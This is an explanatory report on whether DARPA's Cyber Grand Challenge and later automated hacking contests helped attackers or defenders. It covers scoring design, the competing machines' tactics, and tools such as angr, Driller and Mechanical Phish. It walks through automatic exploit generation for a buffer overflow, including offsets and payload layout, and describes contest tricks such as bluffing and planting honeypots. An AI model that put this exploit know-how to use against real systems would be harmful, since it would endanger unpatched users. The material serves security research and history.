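# Did Public Hacking Competitions Speed Up Automated Attacks or Mainly Strengthen Defense?

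## What is an automated hacking competition, and what would show that it helped attackers or defenders?

An automated hacking competition is a public contest in which programs called cyber reasoning systems look for mistakes in other software, prove that the mistakes are real and, in most versions, repair them. Each team builds its program beforehand and cannot intervene once play begins. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) organized the two best-known contests, the Cyber Grand Challenge (2014 to 2016) and the AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025).

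DARPA gave the Cyber Grand Challenge a defensive purpose. It wrote in *CGC* that systems that repair flaws at machine speed may someday overturn "today's attacker-dominated status quo". But the machines in that contest also earned points for successful attacks on their opponents' servers, as Cary (2021) recounts in *Robot Hacking Games*, a study of the Chinese contests that followed. A program that finds flaws can help both attackers and defenders, so whether the contests mainly sped up attacks or mainly strengthened defense depends on what people did with the results.

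The contests descend from capture-the-flag (CTF), a game in which human players break into prepared programs to obtain a secret string, the flag, and sometimes defend their own copies. The hacker conference DEF CON held the first widely recognized one in 1996. LegitBS, which then ran DEF CON's game, described DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge as "Capture The Flag for autonomous computers"; seven machines played its final in August 2016. China held the first of its Robot Hacking Games, modeled on the DARPA event, in late 2017. The AI Cyber Challenge moved to real open-source software and supplied its teams with language models. By then, language-model agents (language models that use tools in a loop to carry out a task) had begun to enter contests designed for people. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reported AI teams in the top 5% of one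 CTF and the top 10% of another. In November 2025, a human team solved all 36 tasks of a contest in which the best AI-assisted team solved 32 (Pogorelec, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, 2026). In a 2026 defense contest for college students, a team of Anthropic's agents finished seventh of 11 (The New York Times, *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown*, 2026).

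### From a flaw to an installed patch

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. Once a flaw is discovered, someone may write an exploit, which is an input or program that uses the flaw to take control, get data or cause disruption. The software's maker writes a patch, a change that removes the flaw, and the people who run the software install it. Cary observes that attackers and defenders both want to automate discovery, but that attackers then want to exploit the flaws and defenders want to patch them. In practice, defenders also use exploits, because a working exploit shows which bugs on a long list an attacker could use. Attackers can also learn a good deal from a patch.

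A small utility in Debian Linux, acpi_listen, copied a name from the command line into a space of 108 bytes (one byte per character) without checking the name's length. A group at Carnegie Mellon University traced this flaw from first crash to working exploit in a 2014 article, *Automatic Exploit Generation*.

The group began with fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs to see which make it fail. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word to a 1990 program that produced streams of random characters. The Carnegie Mellon script was almost as simple. It ran each of 1,168 Debian programs with every single-letter option in turn, followed by a 6,676-byte filename, and stopped any run that lasted more than a second. In about 13 minutes this produced 756 crashes, which the group traced to 52 distinct bugs in 29 programs,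 including acpi_listen.

A crash shows that a program has a mistake, but not that an attacker can use it. In acpi_listen, the 108 bytes reserved for the name were followed in memory by 28 bytes of other data, then by the four-byte address of the instruction to run when the current part of the program finished. A 140-character name was long enough to overwrite that address, so whoever chose the name could choose what the computer ran next.

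Symbolic execution finds such a name by calculation. It treats a program's inputs as unknowns, follows one path through the code and collects the conditions the inputs must meet for the program to take that path. Here the first argument had to be the option "-s", and none of the 140 characters could be a zero byte, because copying stops at a zero. A program called a solver then looks for values that meet all the conditions. A guest on *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, from ForAllSecure, which won the Cyber Grand Challenge, compared fuzzing to guessing an answer quickly and symbolic execution to solving the equation.

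To get from a crash to an exploit, the solver needs one more condition. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, an earlier paper from Carnegie Mellon, wrote it as a formula. An input x is an exploit if

Bug(x) ∧ Exploit(x) = true,

where ∧ means "and". Bug(x) holds when the input makes the program break a safety rule, for example by writing past the end of a space. Exploit(x) holds when the input also passes control to the attacker's own instructions. For acpi_listen this meant that the overwritten address had to point to the place in memory where those instructions stood. Mayhem, the group's tool and later the winner of the Cyber Grand Challenge, solved the whole formula in half a second. Its answer was a "name" made up of 21 bytes of instructions that open a command line, 115 bytes of filler and a four-byte address. Of the 52 bugs, five allowed this kind of takeover, and Mayhem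 wrote exploits for four.

To judge whether a team has found a flaw, a contest requires a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that demonstrates the flaw. In the AI Cyber Challenge, an input that crashed the program could be enough, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), while other contests have required teams to take control of the program or leak its data. The requirement bears on who benefits because attackers and defenders both use the skill of producing a crash, but teams that must show control practice most of what an attacker does.

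A very short patch can fix acpi_listen by refusing any name that does not fit. The patch must also leave the program working. Deleting the "-s" option would stop the exploit, but people who relied on the option would not accept that as a repair. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a patch as a fix that preserves what the software does.

Installing patches is the slow part. A flaw is a zero-day while the software's maker does not know about it or has not yet patched it. Once a patch is out, the flaw becomes an N-day, publicly known but still present on every machine that lacks the patch. The patch can put those machines in more danger, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the mistake. In lecture slides, Brumley described a scenario in which an attacker receives a patch before other regions do, automatically derives an exploit from it within minutes, and attacks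 the users still waiting. Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, as CyberScoop reported, found that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. The median time to a full fix was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier.

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maker first and tells the public only after a patch is released or a deadline passes. Keeping a flaw secret is risky because a second party may independently find it, which is called rediscovery.

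### Five ways a contest can have an effect

A contest lasts only hours or days, so any effect on the balance between attackers and defenders comes through what it leaves behind. It can direct research, release tools, train people and influence where they work, uncover flaws and pass them to someone, and show publicly that something is possible. Evidence about each of these effects could point to offense or defense, but it means little without an estimate of what would have happened without the contest.

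Research follows problems that have a score and a prize, so the papers and grants that come after a contest are evidence of which side it helped. Work on writing exploits counts for offense, while work on patching, or on finding flaws that makers then fix, counts for defense. Much of the work was under way before DARPA's first contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) mentions dozens of tools over four decades, and by 2011 Avgerinos and colleagues had automatically produced 16 exploits across 14 open-source projects, two of them for unknown flaws. The contest therefore did not create automatic exploit writing, but it may have brought separate techniques together. According to *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017), researchers had techniques for finding flaws, exploiting them and protecting against them, but until recently had not focused on combining these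 into one system, as DARPA required. *OSS-CRS* (2026) also traces the cyber reasoning system to that contest. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in a post also titled *Robot Hacking Games*, noted that research on the parts continued without a second contest, though he thought a competition that combines them "uniquely powerful".

Claims of influence can be checked against dates. Manès and colleagues write that the use of fuzzing by attackers and Cyber Grand Challenge teams spurred defenders to adopt it. This can explain only part of the adoption, because Microsoft's tool SAGE was already routinely finding bugs in large applications when *Automatic Exploit Generation* appeared, more than a year before the contest's qualifying round.

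Released tools are harder to assign to a side, because anyone can download them. Finding contest code in a criminal's or an intelligence agency's toolkit would be evidence that the release helped attackers. Software makers running the code on their own products and fixing the flaws it finds would be evidence that it helped defenders. Download figures alone are not evidence for either. A release matters to the extent that it does something that existing free tools, such as the fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop, did not. Cary reports, from a single source, that a team at China's first Robot Hacking Games simply copied code published by a Cyber Grand Challenge participant, and lost. The story shows that people reuse published code, but not whether it helps in a real attack.

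Where contestants work afterwards, and on what, is evidence of whether a contest helped attackers or defenders. A contestant who later writes exploits for a military or a broker adds to offense, and one who builds testing tools or joins a software maker's security team adds to defense, although some employers do both kinds of work. Many entrants were already experts and would probably have had similar careers anyway. A contest plausibly changes more for students, and for teams whose prize money lets them start a company. Cary found that training and selecting talent were among the key objectives of China's first games.

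Some contests also uncover flaws in products that people use. The Cyber Grand Challenge did not, because its machines attacked software that the organizers wrote for the contest. When the targets are real products, it matters who learns of a flaw first. At Pwn2Own, a contest for human hackers, the findings go to the products' makers, whereas a 2018 rule requires participants in Chinese contests to report to the government first (Insurance Journal, 2025). It is evidence that a contest helped defenders if a patch reaches users before any attack, and evidence that it helped attackers if someone uses the flaw in an attack before the patch. Without the contest, the flaw might have stayed unknown, or an attacker might have found it alone. How often each happens depends on the rate of rediscovery.

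Finally, a contest result can change what others attempt even if they never see the code. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *The Coming Era of AlphaHacking?*, a survey by Chinese researchers, credited the Cyber Grand Challenge's success with drawing wide attention to cyber reasoning systems. For offense, the evidence would be a government or gang that started an attack program because of a contest, and for defense, a software maker that paid for automated testing or repair for the same reason. Even a documented case can have several causes. After the 2016 final, Mayhem played against human teams and led two of them for a while. Xu Guibao, who worked at a Chinese government think tank, called this the "AlphaGo incident in the field of cybersecurity". According to Cary, Xu's views were also shaped at about the same time by AlphaGo's victory at the board game Go and by the WannaCry ransomware,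 which spread through networks in China and elsewhere. Xu might well have recommended automation without DARPA's contest, though perhaps later or in another form.

### Better attack tools and more harm

"It helped attackers" can mean that attack tools got better or that more people came to harm, and the first can happen without the second. A machine wrote a working exploit for acpi_listen in half a second, but the Carnegie Mellon group chose that program for *Automatic Exploit Generation* partly because intruders can't normally reach it, so publishing the exploit would do little damage. Modern operating systems also shuffle memory addresses and block instructions from running in memory meant for data. Either protection would usually stop such a simple exploit, though the paper describes ways around both. An exploit leads to harm only if someone with a motive finds a reachable, unpatched machine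 and gets past its other protections.

Capability and harm call for different evidence. In *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, Kovacs (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the most difficult practice network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. This is striking evidence of capability, but the network existed only for the test. Evidence of harm comes from records of real attacks. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, a review by Google's threat intelligence group, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. In Verizon's 2026 study, attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches and by misusing credentials in 13%, according to Information Security Buzz (2026).

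Totals like these do not show how an attacker found a flaw or whose tools the attacker used. They can also rise without any improvement in attack tools, because organizations take longer to install patches. Attributing harm to a contest would require tracing a tool, a person or a flaw from the contest to an attack, and then showing that the attacker had no equally good substitute.

Claims that competitions helped defenders should meet the same strict standard. A machine that writes a correct patch during a contest has shown that it can fix a flaw, but it protects no one until a software maker accepts such a patch for real software and users install it.

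## What did the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge reward, and what did its machines do?

When DARPA (2016) announced the winners of the Cyber Grand Challenge, it restated the aim of patching flaws before adversaries can exploit them. The scoring rules only partly matched that aim. A machine had to repair a program to score anything for it in the qualifying round, but in the final it could earn the maximum for a program it had not repaired.

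More than 100 teams signed up, and 28 took part in the qualifier in June 2015. Their machines had 24 hours to work on 131 previously unseen programs without access to the source code. For each program, a machine could submit a repaired replacement and a proof of vulnerability. The seven highest scorers went on to the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. The final ran for 96 rounds over about nine hours, according to the official archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*.

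The final used 82 challenge sets, each made up of one or more programs that together provided a network service. About 15 were in play at a time. Each machine ran its own copy of every service, and could replace it with a patched version and attack its six rivals' copies.

### How attacking became enough

Four of the organizers, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explained how they designed the scoring. Each challenge set earned

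Score = availability × security × evaluation.

Availability, scored from 0 to 1, measured whether a replacement program still worked. The organizers needed it because anyone can write a perfectly secure program that does nothing. Challenge writers supplied generators that could each produce thousands of test cases, and the organizers also measured how much time, memory and file space the replacement used. Security measured how well the program stood up to attacks, and evaluation was a bonus for proving a flaw. The organizers multiplied the three scores so that a machine could not win by doing only one thing well.

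In the qualifier, security depended largely on reference attacks, which the authors of the challenges had written themselves. A replacement that stopped at least one of them earned

Security = 1 + ½(R + C),

where R, at most 1, measures how well it stopped the reference attacks, and C is 1 if it also stopped every attack that other teams submitted and 0 if it did not. A replacement that stopped no reference attack got 0 for security and therefore 0 overall. Evaluation was 2 for a successful proof and 1 otherwise. A machine that only attacked scored 1 × 0 × 2 = 0.

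The organizers dropped the reference attacks for the final. They expected teams to keep changing their programs as the game went on, so attacks written in advance would probably stop working after the first round. Security became 2 if no rival broke into the program during a round and 1 if any rival did. Evaluation became

Evaluation = 1 + (number of rivals exploited) / 6.

Price and colleagues calculated what different strategies could score under each set of rules. For the final, they assumed a single opponent that did nothing.

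| Strategy | Qualifier | Final, against one idle opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and attack | 4 | 4 |
| Patch only | 2 | 2 |
| Attack only | 0 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 |

A flawed program that nobody attacked now earned as much as a perfectly repaired one. A machine that attacked without patching could earn the full 4, but only against weak opponents. A stronger opponent could find the exploit in its network traffic and send it back at the attacker's own unpatched copy, which would halve the attacker's score. Machines did this in the final. Wiens (2017) wrote in *CGC Wrapup Video*, a message to a security mailing list, that replaying a rival's exploit "was absolutely a thing".

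The final also required a harder proof than the qualifier, where a crash was enough. A machine now had to either crash the program with values it had agreed with the referee in two of the processor's registers, including the one that holds the address of the next instruction, or read four bytes from a secret page of memory. These tasks stood in for taking over a computer and stealing data from it.

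The qualifier's rules favored defense more, but they did not guarantee good repairs. In *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, Team Shellphish (2017), a group from the University of California, Santa Barbara, reviewed other teams' patches. At least one team that qualified had replaced each crashing instruction with a command to quit the program, which earned credit for defense because quitting did not count as crashing. Shellphish had used a subtler version of the same trick, with a patch that quit the program only when an instruction was about to access forbidden memory.

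### When a patch was worth its cost

In the final, replacing a program took it out of service for one round, during which it scored 0. The organizers wanted to imitate the cost of downtime in real businesses and to give rivals a chance to inspect the new version for remaining flaws. The official score was the result of the formula times 100, so a working program that nobody broke into earned at least 200 points a round, and one that a rival exploited could drop to 100.

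Suppose a service stays in play for ten rounds, the guaranteed minimum, and a rival attacks it with a working exploit from round 3 onward. A machine with no exploit of its own for that service loses one round and earns 1,800 points if it patches at the start. If it waits for the attack, it earns 100 points in each of rounds 3 and 4, submits a patch in round 4, earns nothing in round 5, and is safe after that, for a total of 1,600.

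| Strategy | Rival attacks from round 3 | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Patch at the start | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Patch after the first attack | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Never patch | 1,200 | 2,000 |

Patching at the start always loses 200 points, while waiting loses 400, but only if an attack comes. On these assumptions, early patching beats waiting only when rivals successfully attack more than half of the services. The example also assumes a perfect patch, but a patch that added more than 5% to running time or memory use lost points in every round. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) reports that Mayhem's builders sometimes thought it better to leave a flawed service unpatched than to use such a patch.

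Machines had crashed about 70% of the programs in the qualifier, and Shellphish assumed that rivals would exploit a similar share in the final. Its machine, Mechanical Phish, therefore patched almost everything almost at once. But the seven machines proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 challenge sets, or 24%. Shellphish later estimated that it had lost about 17,000 points to downtime alone. By its own recalculation, if it had never patched anything, it would have scored 267,065 instead of 254,452 and won $1 million instead of $750,000. If it had patched each service only after firing its own exploit at rivals, it would have scored 271,506 and won the $2 million first prize.

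In theory, the better strategy was to wait for a successful attack before patching, but a machine could detect that its program had crashed without being able to tell whether the crash had given a rival control. Mayhem relied partly on indirect signs. Its team captain, Alex Rebert, told Vamosi in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* that if Mayhem found a bug within seconds, the team could assume that rivals would find it too, which was a reason to patch. By Shellphish's count, Mayhem patched only ten programs.

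### Exploits, bluffs and traps

A major reason so few flaws were proven was that a crash had to be turned into an exploit. In the qualifier, where a crash was enough, teams found flaws in more than 99 of the 131 programs, according to LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016). In the final, Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced only 15 exploits. Part of the gap came from a programming error that stopped the machine from attacking any service made of several programs. Shellphish attributed the rest to scheduling faults it had been unable to identify.

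Most of the flaws that the machines proved were stack overflows, like the overlong-name flaw in acpi_listen. *DARPA CGC Recap* (Auto, 2017) quotes this summary from an email by Chris Eagle, one of the organizers. Eagle counted only one genuine success against the heap, the memory that a program requests as it runs. Each challenge managed its heap in its own way, which the machines had never seen. But in at least five of the 20 sets, the machines found flaws that the challenge authors had not planted, which is good evidence that the machines could do more than solve prepared puzzles.

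Finding these flaws took a mixture of methods. Brumley wrote that fuzzing produced 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution 33%, but the split understates how much the methods depended on each other. Symbolic execution often worked out how to reach a promising piece of code, where the fuzzer then found the bug. Xandra, the runner-up, used a similar combination. In GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, Xandra's builders rated its defense and availability as good and its offense as average, but said that when it found an exploit, it did so very quickly.

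A machine could attack each rival's copy of a service up to ten times a round, with no penalty for failed attempts. One team's machine guessed at the secret data at random whenever it had no real exploit, and it guessed correctly one time. At least twice, though, it replaced a working exploit with guesses that failed. When ForAllSecure's machine, Mayhem, could crash a program but not exploit it, it sent the crashing input to rivals. ForAllSecure hoped they would patch needlessly and lose a round.

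After another team's exploit had scored, it put the victim's program into an infinite loop, which used up processor time and could slow down the rival's other services. Price and colleagues did not analyze whether this affected anyone's score. The organizers had limited the number of attacks to stop teams from flooding each other with traffic, but they had not ruled out this tactic.

The machines used tricks in defense too. Each could download its rivals' patched programs, so Rubeus, which came fourth, added a honeypot to its own, an obvious flaw meant as bait. The program checked what kind of processor it was running on, so that the flaw looked easy to exploit on a rival's analysis system but no attack could reach it on the contest hardware. Thompson (2018) found in *Effects of a Honeypot on the Cyber Grand Challenge Final Event* that some machines gave up working exploits to attack the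 honeypot. But the honeypot's code seems to have contained a mistake that crashed the service many times and lowered Rubeus's availability score.

Several teams also hid back doors in their patches in case a rival copied and used them, but no rival did. The organizers also found no machine that exploited a flaw a rival's patch had introduced by accident. Shellphish avoided running its heavier analysis on other teams' patches because those teams could fill them with code that crashed or clogged analysis tools.

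Only two teams used the network filter. A filter could block suspicious traffic before it reached a program, but it also slowed the program down, and teams had no reliable way to measure by how much. This surprised the organizers, who had expected teams to move work onto the filter and had added a time penalty to discourage it.

A later message in *DARPA CGC Recap* (2017) described one of the most impressive exchanges of the day, which did involve a filter. An attacking machine got around a protection against injected instructions by reusing fragments of code already in the program. This exposed the address of the secret page in the network traffic. The defender then deployed a crude filter for the first bytes of that address, which stopped the exploit. According to the message, all this took less time than very good human hackers would have needed to get the original exploit working.

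The organizers also wanted machines to correct specific mistakes instead of adding general protections that only hide them, which is partly why they penalized extra memory and processing. But the contest programs were so small that even a minor addition could increase their resource use by a large percentage, so the organizers padded each program with an unneeded PDF file and a pointless calculation on it. Teams discovered the padding before the final, removed it, and used the freed resources for general protections. Many replacement programs used fewer resources than the originals.

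### The machine that did nothing

Mayhem won the final even though it stopped playing properly about halfway through. It had fallen behind in processing the game's data and was submitting answers for rounds that were already over. The team asked DARPA to restart it, but DARPA refused because the rules allowed no human help.

This led fuzyll (2016) to estimate how a machine that did nothing would have scored. Using the published data for all 96 rounds, fuzyll gave the imaginary machine 200 points for each challenge set in each round, or 100 if any team had successfully exploited that set against anyone in that round. The idle machine scored 258,500 and would have come third.

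| Machine | Final score | Challenge sets it exploited | Challenge sets on which rivals exploited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Idle machine (fuzyll's estimate) | 258,500 | 0 | 20 (assumed) |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

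Mechanical Phish exploited the most challenge sets and lost the fewest, but it would have finished behind an idle machine. Mayhem would have beaten the idle machine by 11,542 points, or about 4% of Mayhem's score. It gained that entire margin between rounds 7 and 29 of fuzyll's table. From round 38 onward, it earned almost exactly what the idle machine would have earned.

fuzyll attached two caveats. The calculation relied on the organizers' scores for each round, which fuzyll had not been able to audit in full. It may also have been too kind to the idle machine. If an exploit arrived after every rival had patched, it failed everywhere and left no success in the data, but it would still have worked on a machine that never patched.

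Shellphish's own estimate addresses part of the second problem. It assumed that once any team had exploited a service, an idle machine would lose points on that service in every later round. Under that assumption, the idle machine scored 255,678 and still placed third, but only 1,226 points ahead of Mechanical Phish. Thirteen more exploited rounds would have dropped it to fourth, so its exact rank is uncertain. It is much safer to conclude that an idle machine would have finished around the middle of the field, since pushing it into last place would have taken almost 200 more exploited rounds.

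Small measurement errors may also have affected the real ranking. Shellphish compared availability scores for the first round of each challenge, when no team could yet have changed anything, so all the scores should have been equal. The luckiest and unluckiest teams differed by 1.6 percentage points. Shellphish was the unluckiest, and calculated that noise of this size could have reordered the teams in second through sixth place, but not changed the winner.

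fuzyll nevertheless defended the design. General protections against exploits already existed, and in fuzyll's view the contest was about something harder, which was to understand a particular flaw well enough both to prove it and to fix it. Without reference attacks, only machines that could do both would score consistently. On this view, the success of the idle machine reflected how hard the problem was and how incomplete the machines were. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* also warned against judging DARPA by the result, because it depended on the scores that teams happened to achieve and was hard to foresee.

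This argument holds when many attacks succeed, because a machine that attacks but never patches keeps getting hit, and only one that does both scores close to 4. When attacks rarely succeed, the rules stop rewarding patching. Price and colleagues conceded some of this, writing that reference attacks in the final might have given teams more reason to defend and shown their patching abilities better.

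### Mayhem against human teams

The day after the final, Mayhem entered DEF CON's capture-the-flag contest against 14 human teams, under the same format. DARPA's program manager, Mike Walker, had said that any finish other than last would be "shocking". Mayhem finished last with 72,047 points, against 73,368 for the team just above it and 113,555 for the winners, PPP, from Carnegie Mellon University. LegitBS, which ran the contest, published these scores after correcting an error. It had told some teams that its system would rerun exploits in later rounds, but the system had not been doing so.

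On two of the three days, Mayhem was ahead of some of the human teams. The small gap at the end probably overstates how well it did, because in this format a team earns many of its points just by keeping its programs running. But the conditions were less favorable to Mayhem than in DARPA's final. According to *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, by Mayhem's builder ForAllSecure, the human contest used perhaps a dozen very hard programs instead of a large number of mixed difficulty. Its organizers also had to build their own version of the game system, because DARPA kept the details of the original secret.

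Mayhem had some advantages over people. Brumley, who ran ForAllSecure and also mentored PPP, recalled that PPP's players suspected a line of code but could not work out how to exploit it. The exploit depended on a very complicated combination of branches and values, which Mayhem worked out in a fraction of a second. Brumley thought people were better at deciding where to look and at inventing new kinds of attack.

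### Offense and defense, inside the game and outside it

On the night of the final, Walker told DARPA (2016) that the event had provided "clear proof of principle" for machine-speed defense. It did so in a narrow sense, because machines with no human help wrote patches for unfamiliar programs within minutes, and some of those patches and filters stopped real exploits. But the final did not show how good most of the patches were. In 62 of the 82 challenge sets, no machine proved a flaw, so patches for those services were never tested against an attack known to work.

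Mechanical Phish's results show why offense and defense are hard to compare. It produced patches for 78 challenge sets but had to withdraw 17 of them, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. The 61 acceptable patches were about four times the number of sets it exploited. This does not mean that its defense was four times as good as its offense, because it usually patched without having an exploit, and adding a general protection is much easier than writing an exploit.

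The rules leaned toward offense. Firing an exploit carried no penalty, while installing a patch always meant losing a round. But no machine attacked well enough to benefit much from this, and the skill that earned the most points was often knowing when not to patch a working program.

Outside the game, the balance between attack and defense depends on conditions that the final fixed in advance. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, each of the specially written programs contained at least one memory-corruption flaw that an attacker could trigger over the network. The challenge writers were also told to avoid programs so difficult that no competitor could make progress. Someone searching real software has no guarantee that it contains a flaw or that the available tools can find it.

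The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA had created for the contest. It had no files and offered programs only seven basic services, such as sending and receiving data, while Linux offers hundreds. GrammaTech noted that this simplicity made analysis easier and would have made the machines useless if they had escaped. Shellphish called its own machine "a glorified research prototype" that could handle Linux programs only if they used very few of the system's functions. Many Shellphish members thought that the simple operating system, more than anything else, had made the contest possible.

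Repair was also far simpler than in ordinary computing. A team that submitted a patch in one round had it running two rounds later, a little over ten minutes. No customers put off the update, and no separate organizations had to test it first. Attacking was just as artificial, since the seven teams had the same programs, the same deadline and no reason to fear getting caught.

For these reasons, the scores cannot show whether the contest made real computers safer or easier to attack. But DARPA published all the exploits and patches that the machines produced in the final, and Shellphish released Mechanical Phish itself, so others could use them.

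## How did the Cyber Grand Challenge change research and openly released tools?

Researchers used the contest's tools and test programs mainly to get better at finding flaws, though some of the tools also helped them write exploits. There is less evidence of progress on repair, DARPA's stated aim. Much of this research would probably have happened anyway, but the contest paid for some of it and produced test programs that no one else seems likely to have made.

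### How Driller finds deep flaws

Shellphish entered the 2015 qualifier without DARPA funding, using a prototype its students had built in a few weeks. It received $750,000 for reaching the final. The team recalled spending the next few months mostly on basic research. That work led to a bug-finding tool called Driller and to large improvements in angr, the group's framework for analyzing programs without their source code.

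Driller's design starts from a distinction between general and specific input (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016, *Driller*). General input, such as a user's name, has many valid values, while specific input, such as the name of a command, has only a few. A fuzzer explores general input quickly but rarely guesses specific input. Symbolic execution can calculate the specific value, but it has to follow both paths at every branch that could go either way, and soon there are too many to follow.

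Driller alternates between the two methods. It first runs American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a fuzzer that keeps any altered input that reaches new code and alters it further. When AFL stops making progress, symbolic execution retraces the inputs AFL has found. It follows only the path each input took, so the number of paths doesn't multiply, and looks for branches that every input so far has taken in the same direction. A solver calculates an input that takes the other direction, and AFL resumes from that input. The cycle repeats until the program crashes or time runs out.

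One of the qualifier's programs, which modeled electrical circuits, first required a number to select a mode. Only 13980 and 809110 worked, out of about 4.3 billion possible values. AFL got stuck after reaching 58 blocks of code (short runs of instructions with no branches). Symbolic execution found both numbers from the comparisons in the code. AFL soon got stuck at another check, and after a second round of symbolic execution it reached 271 more blocks. A third round led to another 74, and Driller crashed the program after about two and a quarter hours.

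Stephens and colleagues tested Driller on 126 of the qualifier's 131 programs, leaving out five that each consisted of several communicating programs. Each test lasted up to 24 hours. Symbolic execution alone crashed 16 programs, AFL alone crashed 68, and Driller crashed 77, as many as the qualifier's top-scoring team. But the team had worked under contest conditions, while Driller's builders had extra time to refine their tool. Driller also had 64 processor cores for symbolic execution that went unused when AFL ran alone, although more cores would hardly have helped AFL guess a number like 809110.

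Driller improved modestly on AFL. It crashed 77 programs, and AFL could crash 68 of them (88%) without help. AFL got stuck on 41 programs. Symbolic execution produced new inputs for 13 of those, which led to the other nine crashes. AFL was also developed independently of DARPA. Michał Zalewski, a security researcher at Google, first released it in November 2013, a month after DARPA announced the contest.

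### angr and the writing of exploits

Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues wrote in *(State of) The Art of War* that much research on compiled programs ended as a prototype that other groups could not obtain, so each new group had to rebuild earlier work before improving on it. They designed angr to make this rebuilding fast. With it, they reproduced AEG, Carnegie Mellon's 2011 exploit generator, in a weekend, and Q, another Carnegie Mellon tool, in about three weeks. Q rewrites an exploit to reuse code already in the program, which gets around the ban on running instructions from memory meant for data.

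Because angr was free, anyone could build on techniques that had been hard to obtain, and researchers used it to write exploits. *Automated Exploit and Security Test Generation* (Bui, Iannone and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 67 studies published between 2005 and 2024 and found that seven had used angr. Two of these, FUZE and KOOBE, whose code is also public, produced exploits for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a very widely used operating system.

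This is the clearest path from a tool that contest money helped develop to attacks on real software. But FUZE and KOOBE only work on flaws that have already been found. A user has to supply an input that triggers the flaw, and the tools try to turn it into a more powerful attack. Both attackers and maintainers can use this.

The contest did not create angr, either. Its builders had worked on it for about two years when they described it. The program of a December 2015 conference shows that it was open source before the final (CCC's *A Dozen Years of Shellphish*). The contest gave the builders money and a deadline, which probably helped them improve angr faster.

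### The release of Mechanical Phish

Later in August 2016, the month of the final, Shellphish also published much of Mechanical Phish, the complete system it had entered. As of January 2017, no other team had done so. According to AIxCC, DARPA's second contest, all seven of its finalists agreed to release their systems.

Shellphish released tools for attack as well as defense. The GitHub page for its *Mechanical Phish* project lists a backup exploit writer that uses fuzzing to turn crashes into proofs of vulnerability. Another component tracks secret data through a program and builds a proof that leaks it. In a conference talk, the team offered to show how the released code could find, exploit and patch bugs automatically.

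Mechanical Phish's released code was hard to use. It had more than 100,000 lines, mostly in Python, and Help Net Security's *Open sourced* described the published material as incomplete and jumbled. Mechanical Phish's exploit generators also produced proofs in the contest's own format, for an operating system that nobody used outside the contest. An attacker would have had to do a lot of work to adapt them to ordinary computers, and could have started from angr instead.

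The patching engine, Patcherex, outlasted most contest code. ecosyste.ms' *Patcherex*, an entry in an index of open-source software, records a change as late as March 2025. Someone was still maintaining it then, but the entry doesn't show whether any software maker used it to protect customers.

### A shared set of test programs

DARPA's test programs may have mattered more to research than any of the competing machines. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus* describes 250 of them. Each comes with its source code, inputs that trigger its known flaws, and tests that check whether a patched version still works. For the final, the programs' authors also rated how hard each flaw would be to find, prove and fix.

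A flaw in one of the challenge programs affects no real system, so researchers can publish exploits for it without putting anyone at risk. The collection also made it possible to measure how many flaws a tool misses, which is hard with real software because it does not come with a list of its flaws. The security company Trail of Bits argued in *Your tool works better than mine?* that a common set of tests could speed up the field, as standard benchmarks had done in machine learning.

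But the programs ran only on DECREE, the contest's operating system. Two interns at Trail of Bits adapted them to Linux, OS X and Windows, and the company released the result before the 2016 final. The company had "very high confidence" that all the bugs in the programs were known. In the final, however, the machines exploited unplanned flaws in at least five challenge sets, so the list of known bugs was a good yardstick but incomplete.

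Researchers later used the competition's programs to test several new tools. One was VUzzer, a fuzzer that studies a program's structure to choose better inputs, which they also tested on real applications. Others were QSYM, a faster successor to Driller's approach, and SymCC, which builds symbolic execution into a program when compiling it, so that the analysis runs along with the program.

SymCC's evaluation used 116 of the programs, in Trail of Bits' Linux version, according to the project's page at EURECOM, a French research institute. The programs suited a speed comparison because they include their own small library of standard functions. SymCC normally skips the analysis of such functions and its rivals do not, which would have given it an unfair speed advantage on ordinary software. On the contest programs, SymCC ran about 10 times as fast as QSYM and 12 times as fast as KLEE, an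 older tool that could run only 56 of the 116. SymCC's developers left Driller out of the comparison because angr's Python code was too slow to be of interest.

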